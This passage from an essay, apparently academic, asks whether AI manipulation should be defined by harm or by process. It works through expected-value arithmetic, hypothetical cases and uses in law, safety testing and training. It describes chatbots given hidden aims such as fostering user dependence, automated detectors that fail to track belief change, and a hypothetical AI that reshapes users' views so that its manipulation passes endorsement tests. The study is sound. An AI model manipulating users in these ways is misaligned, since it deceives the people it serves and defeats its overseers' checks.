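*A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) raises a different difficulty, which is that interference with rational thought is a poor test of whether manipulation is unethical if most people decide by intuition and feeling. But the test can work even if the pupil isn't especially rational, because one can ask whether she would have carried on if she had known that the claim about her classmates was made up.

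### Who judges the harm, and when?

People often disagree about what is harmful. When Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4o hidden aims in an experiment, they had to decide beforehand which aims were harmful. One harmful aim was to put productivity above well-being, for example when someone asked whether to spend more time on their career. But a person saving for a first house might consider it good advice to put work first.

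Harm can also appear late. Another harmful aim was to make users dependent on the chatbot, and one of the questions people could ask it began by saying they felt lonely. A lonely user may well feel better after the first evening. If she sees less of her friends a year later, the chatbot has harmed her, but nobody could have measured this while it was steering her. If manipulation requires harm, whether the chatbot manipulated her that first evening depends on how the year turned out, or on someone's forecast of it.

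Normally the company or the AI system makes the forecast. A company has a commercial interest in a favourable one, and an outsider cannot easily check what the system expects. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures harm against a default decision, much as Richens and colleagues do. It proves that an AI's behaviour puts bounds on what its beliefs about the harm its decisions cause could be, so an observer can infer those beliefs from data, but only approximately. Even an exact inference would show only what the system believed about the user, who may still be worse off.

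### What a 60% threshold permits

Suppose a rule allows an assistant to manipulate users whenever it expects this to do them more good than harm. Manipulation gains a user 2 if the assistant is right about what is good for them and costs the user 3 if it is wrong. If the assistant is right with probability *p*, the expected gain is

2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3,

which is positive whenever *p* is above 0.6. So the rule permits manipulation at 61% confidence, when 39 of every 100 users end up worse off. The table gives the results for 1,000 users, assuming that the assistant's confidence is accurate.

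| Confidence | Users who gain 2 | Users who lose 3 | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 550 | 450 | −250 |
| 61% | 610 | 390 | +50 |
| 80% | 800 | 200 | +1,000 |
| 95% | 950 | 50 | +1,750 |

At 61%, the assistant harms 390 people for a total gain of 50, which is less than it would gain by helping 26 people and harming nobody. A rule that only forbids manipulation more likely than not to harm the user is even weaker, since it permits manipulation at 55% confidence, when users lose on average. Even under the stricter rule, an assistant that believes it is right 70% of the time but is actually right 55% of the time will still manipulate users and leave them worse off on average.

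Higher stakes make the rule stricter but don't remove the problem. If a user loses 18 from a mistake instead of 3, the break-even confidence rises to 90%, because 2 × 0.9 = 18 × 0.1. The assistant may then harm nearly one user in ten by that much.

Honest advice can be wrong just as often, so this arithmetic alone is not an objection to manipulation. The objection depends on how many of the mistakes users can catch.

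### If honest advice would work too

If the assistant that is right 80% of the time manipulates 1,000 users and the manipulation always works, the total gain is 1,000. Suppose it gives honest advice instead, and only 600 of the 800 people whom the advice would help follow it. Of the 200 whom it would harm, 50 follow it and 150 refuse because they know something the assistant doesn't, such as that their knee hurts when they run. The total is 600 × 2 − 50 × 3 = 1,050. Honest advice does slightly better although it persuades far fewer people. It would do worse if it persuaded fewer than 575 of the 800.

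I chose these numbers for illustration, so the open question is how persuasive honest advice really is.

Evidence on political persuasion is fairly encouraging. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in which the amount of factual content in a model's messages affected persuasion more than personalisation or model size did. They also cite Lin and colleagues (2025), who found that AI agents persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. But factual claims can be inaccurate, so these results don't show that honest messages are as persuasive as dishonest ones.

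Facts probably help least when people already know them. The heart patient knows why he should take his medicine, and the runner in THE COACH knows why he should run. In such cases, giving up manipulation may harm some people's health. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) makes the related point that persuasion with good aims, such as healthier behaviour or better learning, may still use manipulative means.

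Without the harm condition, people may still use manipulative means, but they have something to justify. Klenk asks whether the good done by a manipulative public health campaign could outweigh what is bad about the manipulation, and whether it matters that some users willingly adopt a manipulative health assistant. Under a harm condition, a campaign that succeeds without harming anyone is not manipulative, so Klenk's first question is settled by definition, without weighing the good against the bad.

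### Four ways to write the definition

Recent proposals suggest four designs.

**Require harm.** *DarkPatterns-LLM* is close to this design, since it classifies manipulation by the harm it does, though it includes harm to autonomy.

**Some definitions drop harm and keep a process condition.** *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn conversations, defines manipulation as strategic and covert influence that interferes with, overrides or bypasses rational deliberation to serve the manipulator's goals. It cites Carroll and colleagues for this definition but leaves out harm, one of their four axes. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, describes manipulation as influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it more broadly, as influencing someone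 to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding.

**Definitions could replace the harm condition with an endorsement test.** Influence that meets a process condition would then be manipulation unless the person would approve of it if they fully understood it. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* contains a similar idea about ethics, that manipulation would be ethical if people made an informed and voluntary decision to join something that will openly manipulate them. The paper adds that these people and the software engineers may not fully understand the consequences.

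Manipulation should be defined by its process, and harm should be recorded separately. Akbulut and colleagues do this by measuring manipulative cues separately from changes in belief and behaviour. Shen and colleagues also identify manipulation before they judge it, and they name three factors that make it more serious: the person's vulnerability, how hard the action is to reverse, and an imbalance of power.

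| Design | THE MENU | THE SURGEON | THE COACH | THE EQUAL OPTIONS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require outcome harm | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Process condition only | Probably manipulation | Probably manipulation | Manipulation | Doubtful |
| Process condition and endorsement test | Depends on whether she would mind the remark | Probably manipulation, since he would want both figures | Manipulation unless he would approve of the guilt | Probably not, since few buyers would mind |
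| Process condition, harm recorded separately | Probably manipulation, no harm, low severity | Probably manipulation, no harm, high severity | Manipulation, no harm to him, risk to other users | Doubtful, no harm to the buyer |

The two designs that identify manipulation by a process condition alone give the same verdicts, but the separate record adds information. All three of Shen and colleagues' factors apply to THE SURGEON, because the patient is ill, cannot undo an operation, and depends on a medical adviser who knows more than he does. So an evaluator could treat the case as serious even though the patient lives longer. None of the factors applies much to a choice of dinner.

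This design also answers an objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a morally neutral definition only moves the problem, because one still has to separate the immoral cases from the rest. One does, but the design lets people argue about harm, vulnerability and consent one by one. They will still disagree about harm, and therefore about how serious a tactic is, but the tactic is recorded either way.

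### A ban, a safety test and a training objective

A legal ban should require harm. *Manipulation and the AI Act* points out that cheating on tests, adultery and promising children rewards for eating vegetables all remain legal, and argues that manipulation becomes a legal wrong only if someone proves a harm beyond social or institutional wrongdoing. A ban on everything that meets a process condition could cover these parents as well as fraudsters. But the ban can require harm even if the definition doesn't, as in the EU's AI Act, which sets a threshold of significant harm. Legislators can then write milder rules for harmless manipulation, such as a duty to tell users that a health app uses guilt.

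The best design for a safety test is to define manipulation by how the model influences people and to record harm separately. Testers work before release, when they can observe what a model does but not what will happen to its users. They also cannot infer one from the other. Shen and colleagues tried four existing automated methods of detecting manipulation or rating persuasion on their conversations, and the scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. A single score that combined tactics and effects would hide this lack of correlation.

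Testers also need more than a list of suspicious phrases. Klenk's example is "you promised to give it to me!", which may be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder. Klenk suggests comparing a system's message with the one it would have sent if it had aimed to show the user their reasons. A large difference would be a sign of manipulation, and testers can look for it without knowing whether the user benefited.

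A training objective on manipulation should not consider whether the user benefits. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes training principles of this kind, under which people should be influenced only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstration and well-reasoned argument. The principles prohibit exploiting cognitive biases, undisclosed nudging toward conclusions, and epistemic paternalism, which is roughly managing what people believe for their own good. They make no exception for good results, so the wording in THE SURGEON would violate them.

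The 60% calculation shows why an exception would be risky. Suppose a developer rewards the gains and penalises the losses from manipulation, and the model is right about users 61% of the time. Over 1,000 conversations, the rewards add up to 1,220 and the penalties to 1,170, so training would make the model better at manipulating people, including the 390 it was wrong about. A developer can still penalise harmful manipulation more heavily than harmless manipulation, as long as all manipulation gets some penalty.

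These principles also have drawbacks. Read literally, "evidence, demonstration, well-reasoned argument" would rule out a tutor cheering up a discouraged pupil. The people who label examples for training may also miss manipulation, since Klenk reports that users have a questionable record of spotting it.

An endorsement test doesn't suit any of the three purposes well on its own, but it can provide an exception to the penalty when users knowingly ask for pressure. Rewarding a model for users' approval is much more dangerous, because the model's influence can produce the approval. Klenk imagines an AI system that changes users' views of manipulation until they regard covert influence and induced mistakes as legitimate persuasion. The system's influence on those users would pass any endorsement test, and Klenk thinks designers and regulators should not fully revise their theory of manipulation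 to match the users' new views.
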